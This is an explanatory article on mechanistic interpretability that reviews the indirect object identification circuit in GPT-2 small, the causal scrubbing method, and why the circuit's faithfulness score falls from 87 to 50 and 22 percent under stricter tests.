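# Causal scrubbing of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

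## The IOI circuit and its original score of 87 percent

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out, part by part, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers often describe their findings as a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that they claim carries out one behaviour. The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is among the most studied. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It consists of 26 attention heads, and the team measured 87 percent of the model's usual performance with every other head switched off. Alexandre Variengien later tested the same circuit with a stricter method called causal scrubbing, and it kept 50 percent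 in one version and 22 percent in a more specific one.

### The task and the model

An IOI prompt names two people, names one of them again, and stops just before the other name should appear. The standard example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject. The four positions that matter in the prompt are IO (the word "Mary"), S1 and S2 (the first and second "John"), and END (the last word, "to"). Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, with names from a list of 100 and random places and objects. Either name can come first.

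The model outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Success on IOI is measured by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". But the logit difference compares only the two names, and the correct name gets a probability of only 49 percent on average. A circuit can therefore score perfectly on logit difference without explaining why the model predicts a name at all.

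GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, while an MLP processes each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running vector at each position that later layers use as input. To determine where to copy from, a head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one, and positions with better matches get more attention. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

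### From the repeated name to the answer

In outline, the circuit finds the names in the prompt, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the remaining name. Wang and colleagues traced it backwards from the output using a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on an IOI prompt but replaced the signal from one head to one chosen destination with the signal from a prompt with different names, then measured how far the logit difference fell.

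The circuit's computation starts at S2, the second "John". Duplicate token heads there attend back to S1 and write to the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads provide the same information in two steps. First, at the word after S1 ("went"), previous token heads record that "John" came just before. Then, at S2, the induction heads match the new "John" to this record and attend to "went". Their output works as a pointer to S1 in this circuit, although induction heads usually help predict that whatever followed a word last time will follow it again.

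S-inhibition heads then carry the information to END. They attend mostly to S2 and write into the queries of the name mover heads, which lowers those heads' attention to "John". The name movers therefore attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Wang and colleagues checked the copying separately by passing names through each name mover's weights as if the head attended only to that name. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

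| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after S1 | record which word came before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | mark the name as repeated |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | mark the name as repeated, via the word after S1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | turn attention away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | copy the remaining name |
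| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | lower the score of the copied name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 (much like name movers); 9.7, 10.2, 11.2, 11.9 (less alike) | END | copy names when the name movers are missing |

These lists add up to 26 heads, although the abstract of the conference version, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023), gives 28. The lists are also specific to one network. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads whose activity, when swapped in from another prompt, makes the model give that prompt's answer. The set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five models with the same architecture but different random seeds. All six models were between 98.9 and 99.8 percent accurate.

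What exactly do the S-inhibition heads pass on? Wang and colleagues found two signals. The token signal carries the identity of the repeated name ("avoid John"), while the position signal carries the location of its first occurrence ("avoid the name at S1"). To separate the two, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output from altered prompts. With both signals intact the logit difference was 3.55. Random names in the same places left the position signal correct and made the token signal useless, and the difference fell to 2.45. When they exchanged the positions of IO and S1 but kept the subject the same, it dropped to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Inverting both signals gave −3.16. A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried:

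$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The mean error is 7 percent of the baseline, and position has more than twice the effect of identity. The position signal seems to be relative, encoding how far back S1 lies from S2, since lengthening the opening of the sentence made no difference. The signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Altering the position information in their output caused a drop at least 88 percent as large as the same alteration in the S-inhibition heads did.

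The circuit includes negative name movers, which work against the right answer. They attend to the same names as the name movers but lower the copied name's logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that this was a hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later examined one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's effect. On IOI prompts, the right answer is a name that has already appeared, so suppressing it hurts performance. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) found that removing both negative name movers raised the logit difference by 2.27 on average.

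The account did allow one successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the duplicated name, then duplicating both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompts, and the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. When the added sentence mentioned the subject instead, the share fell to 0.4 percent. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

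### How the circuit scored 87 percent

To measure what a circuit does alone, everything outside it has to be switched off. Wang and colleagues did this with mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Averaging removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Setting the outputs to zero is cruder, because later layers may depend on a head's typical output as a constant background, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results.

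The choice of reference set determines what the ablation removes. The team first averaged over IOI prompts. This obscured which name was repeated, but the average still indicated that some name was repeated, because that is true of every IOI prompt. Ablating the duplicate token and induction heads therefore had little effect, so both classes of heads looked unimportant even though they matter. The published version averages over the ABC distribution, which fills the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". No name repeats in these prompts, so the average contains no information about a repetition. To preserve grammatical information, the team averaged separately for each template, since the same position might hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

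Write $F(M)$ for the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ for that of the model with every head outside the circuit ablated. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as the gap between the two, so a smaller number is better:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

Later work usually quotes the share that remains, the faithfulness score:

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} = \frac{3.56 - 0.46}{3.56} = \frac{3.10}{3.56} \approx 87\%$$

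A table in the paper's appendix implies a logit difference of 2.62 for the complete circuit, which would make the score 74 percent instead of 87. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes in method and got a wide range of scores. The score rose with the number of ABC prompts in the average, and it was higher for prompts that name the subject first. It fell when they replaced the averages with a head's output on a single other prompt (resampling ablation). When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score was well above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model does. Scores also varied a great deal between individual prompts, so the 87 percent average is a poor guide to how well the circuit matches the model on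 any one sentence.

The test was lenient in two ways. First, Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left all the MLPs running, so the circuit's 87 percent includes whatever the MLPs contribute. The MLPs matter for this task. Removing any one MLP after the first layer does little harm, but removing all the later ones together takes the logit difference to −1.1. Second, the test ablated whole heads rather than the connections between them, so a head in the circuit received the output of every earlier head that was still running, even if the explanation gives that connection no role.

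### Gaps the paper already reported

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed the three they had found from the full model at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5 percent because other heads took over the copying. The team picked out the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, while the other four split their attention between the two names or favour the subject.

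Interpretability researchers now call this self-repair, and it is a problem for any method that judges a component by the effect of removing it. On one template, Erramilli found that removing the name movers reduced performance by 0.463 logits and removing the backups reduced it by 0.350. If the two groups worked independently, removing both would reduce it by 0.813, but the measured reduction was 1.869. Testing each group alone therefore greatly understates their combined importance.

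Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so might reward spare capacity. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, since McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in models trained without it. They also traced 39 percent of the self-repair on IOI to the two negative name movers. Once the name movers stop writing "Mary", these heads have nothing to suppress, so they stop lowering the answer's score. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found partial self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. It varied a lot between prompts, and they doubted that it has a single cause.

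Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later heads already counteract a head before it is ablated, and that ablation reduces this opposition rather than switching anything on. They varied the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps and measured the response of the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven responded roughly linearly, all in opposition to the name movers, and head 10.7 responded about seven times as strongly as the next strongest. These results fit the copy suppression explanation well. The sample is small, however, and they acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a linear response from other smooth curves.

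Backup heads are the reason the paper did not stop at faithfulness. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for the same task and either one is enough. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful and would still miss half of what the model does. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness: circuit and model should stay alike when the same heads are missing from both. For a set of circuit heads $K$, the incompleteness score is

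$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

and it should be small for every possible $K$. There are far too many sets to try them all. Random sets gave small scores, and so did removing one whole class of heads at a time. Then the team ran a greedy search, which built up $K$ one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, and it found sets that scored up to 3.09. With those heads gone from both, the circuit and the model were 3.09 logits apart. That is also 87 percent of 3.56, but the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence, and here a high number is bad. The sets mixed heads from several classes (one contained 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2), and the authors could not say what the circuit was missing.

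The third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing the head as well would change the result. S-inhibition head 8.10 passes easily, because removing it after the other three S-inhibition heads lowers the result from 1.01 to 0.24. Backup head 9.0 only just passes, changing the result from 0.45 to 0.41. All 26 heads changed the result by at least 1 percent of the original logit difference.

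Wang and colleagues also scored a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers and only the clearest duplicate token and induction heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, probably partly because it leaves out the negative name movers, which lower the logit difference. Without those two heads, the full circuit's logit difference is 4.07, higher than the intact model's. So a circuit can get closer to the model's score by omitting heads that the model uses. Completeness tests distinguished the two circuits to some extent. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete, but both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

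## How causal scrubbing tests an explanation

Faithfulness and completeness scores evaluate only the list of heads in a circuit. Wang and colleagues also described what each class of heads computes and where its information comes from, but ablating everything outside the circuit can't check those descriptions. If the S-inhibition heads worked in an entirely different way, the circuit would still score 87 percent. Causal scrubbing tests the descriptions too. It simultaneously makes every activation replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right, then measures how much of the model's performance remains. Lawrence Chan and seven co-authors introduced the method in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of forum posts from December 2022, where they applied it to a parenthesis checker and to induction heads. Variengien reported the IOI results separately in a later forum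 comment.

### Writing the explanation down

The researcher first turns the explanation into a formal hypothesis, which has three parts:

- $G$ is a graph of the model's computation. Its nodes are steps such as the output of an attention head, and its arrows show which steps feed which. Researchers may rearrange the graph, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as it gives the same output as the model on every input in the dataset.
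- $I$ is a simpler interpretation graph, whose nodes compute features that a person can understand.
- $c$ is a map that assigns each node of $I$ to its own node of $G$. Wherever $I$ has an arrow between two nodes, $G$ must have one between their counterparts.

Under the hypothesis, any node of $G$ without a counterpart in $I$ is unimportant. For the other nodes, causal scrubbing tests the claim that if two inputs give the same value at a node of $I$, exchanging their activations at the matching node of $G$ should make no difference. It tests this weaker claim because the map does not specify how the model encodes a feature as numbers.

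Redwood Research illustrates this with a toy model that takes three numbers. Steps A, B and C each read the numbers and feed a final step, D. According to the hypothesis, A computes whether the first number is above 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of them is. Step C and the third number don't matter. Now take the inputs (5,6,7) and (8,0,4):

| Step | Hypothesised feature | (5,6,7) | (8,0,4) | Exchange allowed? |
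|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first number above 3 | true | true | yes |
| B | second number above 3 | true | false | no |
| C | none | – | – | yes |
| D | either of the two above 3 | true | true | yes |

While the model runs on (5,6,7), the researcher can therefore replace the activation of A with its activation on (8,0,4). The same goes for D, even though B has different values on the two inputs. Under the hypothesis, only the first number matters inside A, so the researcher can also replace the second and third with numbers from any input.

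### The algorithm, from output to input

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows. It works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and start at the output node.
2. For each important node that feeds the current node, draw a new input that agrees with the current input on that node's hypothesised value. Then move to that node and repeat the procedure with the new input.
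3. For the unimportant nodes that feed the current node, take the activations from a random input. All the unimportant nodes feeding one node share the same random input.
4. On reaching the input, stop and return the numbers drawn for it. Then compute every node from its replaced inputs, up to the output.

In symbols, if $x$ is the current input and $n$ is an important node of $I$, step 2 draws $x'$ uniformly from

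$$\{x' \in D : n(x') = n(x)\}$$

where $D$ is the dataset. In the toy model, suppose the reference input is (5,6,7). For D the algorithm needs an input with at least one of the first two numbers above 3, and it might draw (8,0,4). For A it then needs a first number above 3, say from (9,1,2), and for B a second number of 3 or less, say from (1,2,6). Of (9,1,2), A receives only the 9, and its other two numbers come from yet another input. The scrubbed model ends up running on a patchwork that may contain nothing from (5,6,7), yet its answer should still be "true".

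Repeating this for many reference inputs gives the scrubbed model's average performance. If $f$ is the measure of performance and $h$ the hypothesis, an accurate hypothesis should give

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{scrubbed}}(h, D) \approx \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$$

Redwood Research used the loss as $f$. The loss increases as the model assigns less probability to the right answer. Any other quantity that can be averaged, such as the logit difference, can also be used.

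The first number matters to A but not to B, so the algorithm has to preserve it for A and randomise it for B, which it could not do with a single copy of the input. Causal scrubbing therefore gives every path from input to output its own copy, which turns the graph into a tree. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that this can mix more inputs in the output than ordinary patching can. Suppose the input feeds two steps, the first step also feeds the second, and both feed the output. Ordinary patching can mix at most two inputs, because the output depends only on the values of the two steps. With separate copies, each of the three paths through the graph can carry a different input.

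In the worst case, the computing time for causal scrubbing grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph. For example, if every layer has two routes to the next, ten layers contain 1,024 paths.

### Why resample?

Redwood Research argues that when researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its output contains no information about the current input that the task requires. Resampling ablation tests this claim directly by replacing the output with the component's output on another random input, which is normal for the component but unrelated to the right answer. Researchers rarely mean that the output has no effect at all on later layers. Replacing it with enormous numbers would be a fair test of that stronger claim, but almost any model would fail it.

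Zero and mean ablation instead test whether the model would still work with the component deleted. The average of many activations may be a value the component never produces, and its effect on later layers is hard to predict. For example, fixing an irrelevant component at its average might happen to raise a model's estimates of some quantity. The component would then look important on data where the estimates were already too high, and removing it would seem to improve the model on data where they were too low.

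Fixed values also remove variation, which can hide what a component does. Redwood Research imagines a model trained with dropout, in which a backup module turns on whenever the main module outputs zero. If the main module's average output is zero, both zero and mean ablation turn on the backup, and the main module looks useless. Resampling keeps the main module active but makes its output wrong for the current input, so the backup stays off and performance drops. This example is hypothetical, but the IOI circuit's backup name movers show that real models contain backups of some kind.

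### The parenthesis checker and the choice of baseline

To report a result, Redwood Research converts the scrubbed model's loss into a share recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The intact model scores 100 percent and the baseline scores 0. The share can also be negative or exceed 100 percent, and the authors treat it as a way to compare hypotheses rather than as a true fraction.

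They first studied a three-layer transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and a count from right to left never finds more opening than closing ones. The hypothesis made three claims. The first was that only three heads pass important information directly to the output, with two checking that the counts are equal and that the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and the third checking the running count. The second was that the first two heads get their information from an earlier head that measures the proportion of opening parentheses. The third was that the check of the running count consists of separate checks at every position.

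The baseline was 4.30, the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the strings. The authors chose it because they wanted to explain the model's guesses, and someone with no explanation would see no connection between inputs and outputs. The intact model's loss was 0.0003. The last column below recalculates the shares using a different baseline of 0.573, the loss from always giving "balanced" a probability of 26 percent, its frequency in the data.

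| Claims tested | Loss | Share recovered (shuffled labels) | Share recovered (constant guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because each added detail permits more replacements. The full hypothesis mixes up to 51 inputs in a single run, so there are many places where a small error can lower the score.

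But 72 percent is much less impressive than it sounds, because the constant guess, which ignores the string, would score 87 percent on the same scale. One author acknowledged in a later comment that the full hypothesis does worse than this guess, but maintained that the explanation was still meaningful. The scrubbed model's accuracy partly supports this view. It classifies 82 percent of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right for 74 percent. Its loss is high because it is as confident as the original model when it is wrong, and confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. The percentage therefore depends on the baseline and the measure of performance as well as on the hypothesis, and the meaning of a given value is still disputed.

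### Induction heads: from 35 to 86 percent

The second application, to a small language model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, used yet another baseline. Redwood Research tested the model on web text at points where induction tends to help, and its loss was 0.160. When they gave unrelated text to the induction heads alone, the loss rose to 0.213. They scored hypotheses from 0 to 100 percent across this difference of 0.053, so even a hypothesis that recovered nothing would leave most of the model's language ability intact. The test was also simpler than the full algorithm, because the important paths kept the original text and everything else used one other text.

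The standard account of an induction head makes three claims: the head's query depends only on the current word, its key comes from a head that records the previous word, and what it copies depends only on the word it attends to. Tested separately, these claims recovered 51, 79 and 90 percent of the loss, but tested together they recovered only 35 percent.

The next hypotheses let more information through, one step at a time. The first included the typical effect of all the first-layer heads, each with its average attention to the current or previous word, which brought the share to 62 percent. Allowing queries and keys to depend on the last three words, so that the head could match phrases rather than only single words, raised it to 76 percent. Three first-layer heads remained a problem because they attend to every earlier copy of the current word, so their attention varies from text to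 text. Leaving these heads and the previous-word head entirely unscrubbed gave 91 percent but explained less about them. The preferred hypothesis was the more specific claim that the three heads act as though they attended only to the current word, and it recovered 86 percent.

Causal scrubbing was useful here because each low score showed that the hypothesis was missing something, and testing the paths separately showed where to look. But the final hypothesis is much less tidy than the standard account, and the authors describe it as neither fully specific nor fully understandable to a person.

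### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

A low score shows that a hypothesis is wrong or incomplete, but a high score is weaker evidence that it is right. The simplest way to get a high score is to claim very little. As Jenner and colleagues note, an interpretation graph that passes the whole input from node to node allows no replacements, so its score is always perfect.

Leaving components that harm performance out of a hypothesis also inflates its score, because causal scrubbing disables them and the resulting gain can make up for losses elsewhere. Redwood Research gives the negative name movers as an example.

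Something similar can happen with noise. For two quantities $X$ and $Y$,

$$\text{Var}(X+Y) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) + 2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y)$$

If two noisy activations tend to err in the same direction, drawing them from separate inputs removes the covariance and makes their sum less noisy. The scrubbed model can then perform better than one that preserves the real correlation. Redwood Research found a related problem in the parenthesis checker. One version of claim 3 recovered 77 percent. Splitting the activation at each position into parts and drawing the parts from different strings raised this to 84 percent, even though the hypothesis had become more specific. Redwood concluded that the gain was not legitimate, because the mixing had diluted stray signals that would otherwise have made the head's output indicate an unbalanced string.

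Errors can also cancel across inputs, because the method compares averages. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) built small examples with known explanations in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. In one, the model should report whether two binary digits differ, but it returns the first digit and is wrong half the time. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second digit, so causal scrubbing preserves that digit and randomises the first. The model's answers change, but it is still wrong half the time, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 percent.

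In another example, the model adds four numbers and mistakenly adds 2 to the total. The last number is always 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis leaves it out. Resampling that number removes the error in a quarter of cases, doubles it to 4 in another quarter and leaves it at 2 in the rest, so the average error is still 2. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss recovered on individual inputs instead of the average, and being cautious with models that do badly on the task. GPT-2 small is very good at IOI, but the logit difference has no upper limit, so gains on some prompts could still offset losses on others.

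Finally, causal scrubbing can't tell apart two features that always occur together in the dataset, since both permit the same replacements. Strongly correlated features can also be hard to tell apart. In an early test of claim 1 alone, Redwood Research assumed that two of the parenthesis checker's heads only compare the number of opening and closing parentheses, and recovered 88 percent. Adding the check on the first parenthesis raised this to 93 percent. Redwood Research acknowledges that the first score gave no clear sign that anything was missing. The researchers had learned of the extra check from earlier work on the model.

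Their proposed remedy for inflated scores is an adversary, a person or program that tries to change the score by making the hypothesis more specific. The combined hypothesis permits a replacement only if both the original and the adversary's addition permit it. If someone has left out the negative name movers, the adversary adds them, which restores their harmful effect and lowers the score. In the parenthesis checker, the adversary would require the parts of each activation to come from the same string, which would bring the 84 percent back to 77. The authors had not worked out what to do when the adversary needs to divide the model's computation in a way that doesn't fit the original graph.

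### Causal abstraction

A related approach, causal abstraction, changes the interpretation as well as the network. The researcher sets a variable in the interpretation to a new value, makes the matching change in the network and checks that both give the same result. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network but uses the interpretation graph only to select inputs. Causal scrubbing therefore tests whether performance survives changes that shouldn't matter, while causal abstraction also tests whether the output changes as predicted when something important changes.

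Neither causal scrubbing nor causal abstraction is stricter in every case. Jenner and colleagues found that causal abstraction can reject the empty hypothesis that passes the whole input along, which causal scrubbing always accepts. But causal scrubbing's separate copies of the input produce combinations of activations that causal abstraction never tests, and a hypothesis may fail only on those.

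## The two scrubbing runs on the IOI circuit: 50 and 22 percent

Variengien did this work at Redwood Research and published the IOI results as a comment on the forum LessWrong, under the post that accompanied the original paper. The comment reports two runs, which differ in how much they let the model's MLPs contribute.

### Two prompts at a time

Variengien borrowed the set-up from Redwood's induction head experiments. Each real prompt gets a partner with the same template but random names for the subject and the indirect object. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the partner might be "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". Paths in the circuit carry information from the real prompt, and all other paths carry information from the partner. The score is the average logit difference over 100 prompts.

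*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes this design as roughly equivalent to resampling ablation of everything that is unimportant under the hypothesis. Each node of the interpretation graph passes on its whole input, so the hypothesis specifies which routes matter but not which features they carry. Variengien's runs therefore tested whether information on the circuit's routes is enough to do the task. They did not test whether the duplicate token heads signal a repetition or whether the S-inhibition heads pass on a position. Adding these claims to the hypothesis would probably lower the scores further.

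The percentages are shares of the intact model's logit difference, so 0 percent means no preference between the two names. Zero is a natural baseline because if every path carried the partner prompt, the model would be choosing between Alice and Tom and should not favour Mary over John.

### What each run left open

The first run tested the circuit as the paper describes it. Information from the real prompt could pass through the circuit's heads and through any MLP along the way, but not through any other head. Following the paper's circuit diagram, Variengien also treated each head's queries, keys and values separately, as well as the positions in the prompt. The separation matters because a head can help performance through one input of a later head and hurt it through another. Wang and colleagues found that duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 raise the logit difference through the S-inhibition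 heads' values but lower it through their keys.

Leaving the MLPs open is fair because the paper made no claims about them. When Wang and colleagues traced one head's effect on another, they counted signals that passed through MLPs as direct. In this run the logit difference was 1.854, or 50 percent of the intact model's. At that difference, "Mary" is about six times as probable as "John".

The second run made the hypothesis specific about MLPs too. Between the circuit's heads, only direct connections through the residual stream carried information from the real prompt. The name movers' keys and values at IO and S1 came from the first MLP, which seems to prepare the names for later layers. Wang and colleagues found that removing this MLP alone makes the model prefer the wrong name, and they used its output to check that the name movers copy names.

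The paper does not explain how the heads at the start of the circuit get all their inputs, or how the S-inhibition heads know where to attend. Variengien therefore left every path from the prompt open, through any head or MLP, to these inputs:

- the queries of the S-inhibition heads at END
- the queries of the duplicate token and induction heads at S2
- the keys and values of the duplicate token heads at S1 and IO
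- the values of the previous token heads at S1 and IO

The logit difference fell to 0.831, or 22 percent, which makes "Mary" only 2.3 times as probable as "John".

One path through the model shows what the second run removed. Duplicate token head 3.0 receives information from the first "John" and writes a signal at S2 that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition head 8.6 reads this signal and writes its own at END. The MLP in layer 8 transforms the signal from 8.6 and adds the result to the residual stream, where name mover 9.9 uses it in its query and attends to "Mary". In the first run, this whole path carries the real prompt. In the second, the MLP's contribution comes from the partner prompt, so head 9.9 gets the signal only as 8.6 wrote it.

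But the second run is also less strict than the first in one way, because the inputs in the list above can draw on heads outside the circuit, which the first run scrubbed. Opening those paths may have recovered some performance, in which case closing the routes through the MLPs lowered the score by more than the 28 points between the two runs.

| | Original test | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
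| Replacement | average over ABC prompts | one partner prompt | one partner prompt |
| What the test replaces | whole heads | paths | paths |
| MLPs between circuit heads | left running | open | closed |
| Heads outside the circuit | closed | closed | open only to the listed inputs |
| Logit difference | 3.10 | 1.854 | 0.831 |
| Share of the intact model's | 87% | 50% | 22% |

### Checking the figures

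Variengien did not report the intact model's logit difference, but the percentages imply it. Dividing 1.854 by 0.50 gives 3.71, and dividing 0.831 by 0.22 gives 3.78. Allowing for rounding, both fit a value of about 3.7. This is slightly above the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, but a sample of 100 could easily differ by that much by chance.

For both runs, Variengien gives a standard deviation of 2.127 across prompts. The standard error of the average is much smaller:

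$$\frac{2.127}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.21$$

That is about 6 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 39 to 61 percent for the first run and from roughly 11 to 34 percent for the second. The exact scores are therefore uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them, and even less likely to explain the gap between 50 and 87 percent.

One of the printed figures is probably wrong. Variengien gives a standard deviation of 2.127 for both runs, but also expresses it as a percentage of the original logit difference, 57 percent for the first run and 64 percent for the second. If the baseline is the same, these percentages should be equal. The first is consistent, since 2.127 is 57 percent of 3.7, but 64 percent of 3.7 would be about 2.4. Most likely the 2.127 in the second result was copied from the first, though the error could be in the percentage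 instead. Neither error would affect the averages of 50 and 22 percent.

The large spread does matter for individual prompts. Variengien put the intact model's standard deviation at about 30 percent of the average, or roughly 1.1, so scrubbing about doubled it. If the scrubbed results follow a bell curve, the scrubbed model prefers the wrong name on about one prompt in five in the first run and one in three in the second. The intact model does so on fewer than one in a hundred.

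Variengien did not know where the noise came from, but suspected that different names trigger different structures inside the model. The sentence templates may also contribute, because *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) extracted separate circuits for individual IOI prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the circuits differed between templates. The design also adds some noise, because each real prompt has only one partner and some partners may do more damage than others.

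Variengien also describes the partner prompts as having a random subject and indirect object, which implies that the subject's name still occurs twice. If so, they are less neutral than the original test's ABC prompts, in which no name repeats. Even with the wrong names, a partner prompt may still indicate which position holds the repeated name. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on the S-inhibition heads, the position signal alone preserved a logit difference of 2.45. Heads outside the circuit might therefore have helped the scrubbed model by passing on the partner's position information, in which case 50 and 22 percent overstate the circuit's contribution.

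This inference depends on whether the partner kept the order of the names. With random names in the opposite order, Wang and colleagues measured −1.96. If half the partners had the opposite order, the help and harm would nearly cancel on average and show up as extra noise. Wang and colleagues also replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads, which Variengien's runs preserved, so their experiment can't show how much information leaked through other heads.

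### From 87 to 50 percent

The first run is the right comparison for the original 87 percent, since both leave the MLPs alone. Variengien gives two reasons for the difference. First, resampling is more destructive than averaging here. Second, causal scrubbing selects paths, while the original test selected whole heads. For example, the original test let the name movers at END read the correct output of the induction heads at S2, a connection that is not in the circuit and that causal scrubbing removes.

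The change from averaging to resampling came with a change from whole heads to paths, so we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed. Separating their effects would also require resampling with whole heads and averaging with paths. Miller and colleagues did the former and approximated the latter by ablating individual connections.

Their results support the first reason. The drop in the score with resampling was statistically significant when they replaced whole heads (p = 0.00001), but not when they replaced individual connections.

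The score also rises with the number of prompts in the average, which supports the same conclusion because resampling is equivalent to averaging over a single prompt. Miller and colleagues needed only about four prompts to reproduce the reported 87 percent. They suspect that the original code divided the intended number of prompts among the templates, which would have left very few for each. If so, the original test was already closer to resampling than its description suggests, and averaging over more prompts would have widened the gap to 50 percent.

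Why should a single prompt do more damage than an average? Let $x$ be the activations inside the circuit, $y$ the replacements outside it and $f$ the resulting logit difference. As a commenter on the forum post by Miller and colleagues pointed out, mean ablation computes the left side of the following expression, while resampling over many prompts estimates the right:

$$f(x, \mathbb{E}[y]) \quad \text{versus} \quad \mathbb{E}[f(x, y)]$$

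The two are always equal only if $f$ is linear in $y$, and a transformer is not linear. Miller and colleagues suggest that a good average only removes information, while a single prompt or a noisy average over a few prompts pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer.

They saw a clear case of this in another circuit, which recalls the sports that famous athletes play. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right one of three sports 33 percent of the time, the same as random guessing. With resampling, accuracy fell to 0 even with the circuit intact, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. This effect should be weaker in IOI, because the partner prompt pushes the model towards Tom or Alice, and raising their scores does not directly change the difference between Mary's and John's. The damage must come mostly from indirect effects,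 such as changes in where later heads attend.

Replacing activations with averages can be a harsher test than resampling them. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluated its circuits by resampling and then repeated some of the tests with averages. Two circuits for completing Python documentation, one in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0 with averages, while a third, in Llama-3.2-1B, scored 0.92. A circuit may work only with the kind of replacement used to find it. Wang and colleagues used both kinds for the IOI circuit, tracing connections by substituting activations from single ABC prompts and scoring the finished circuit with averages.

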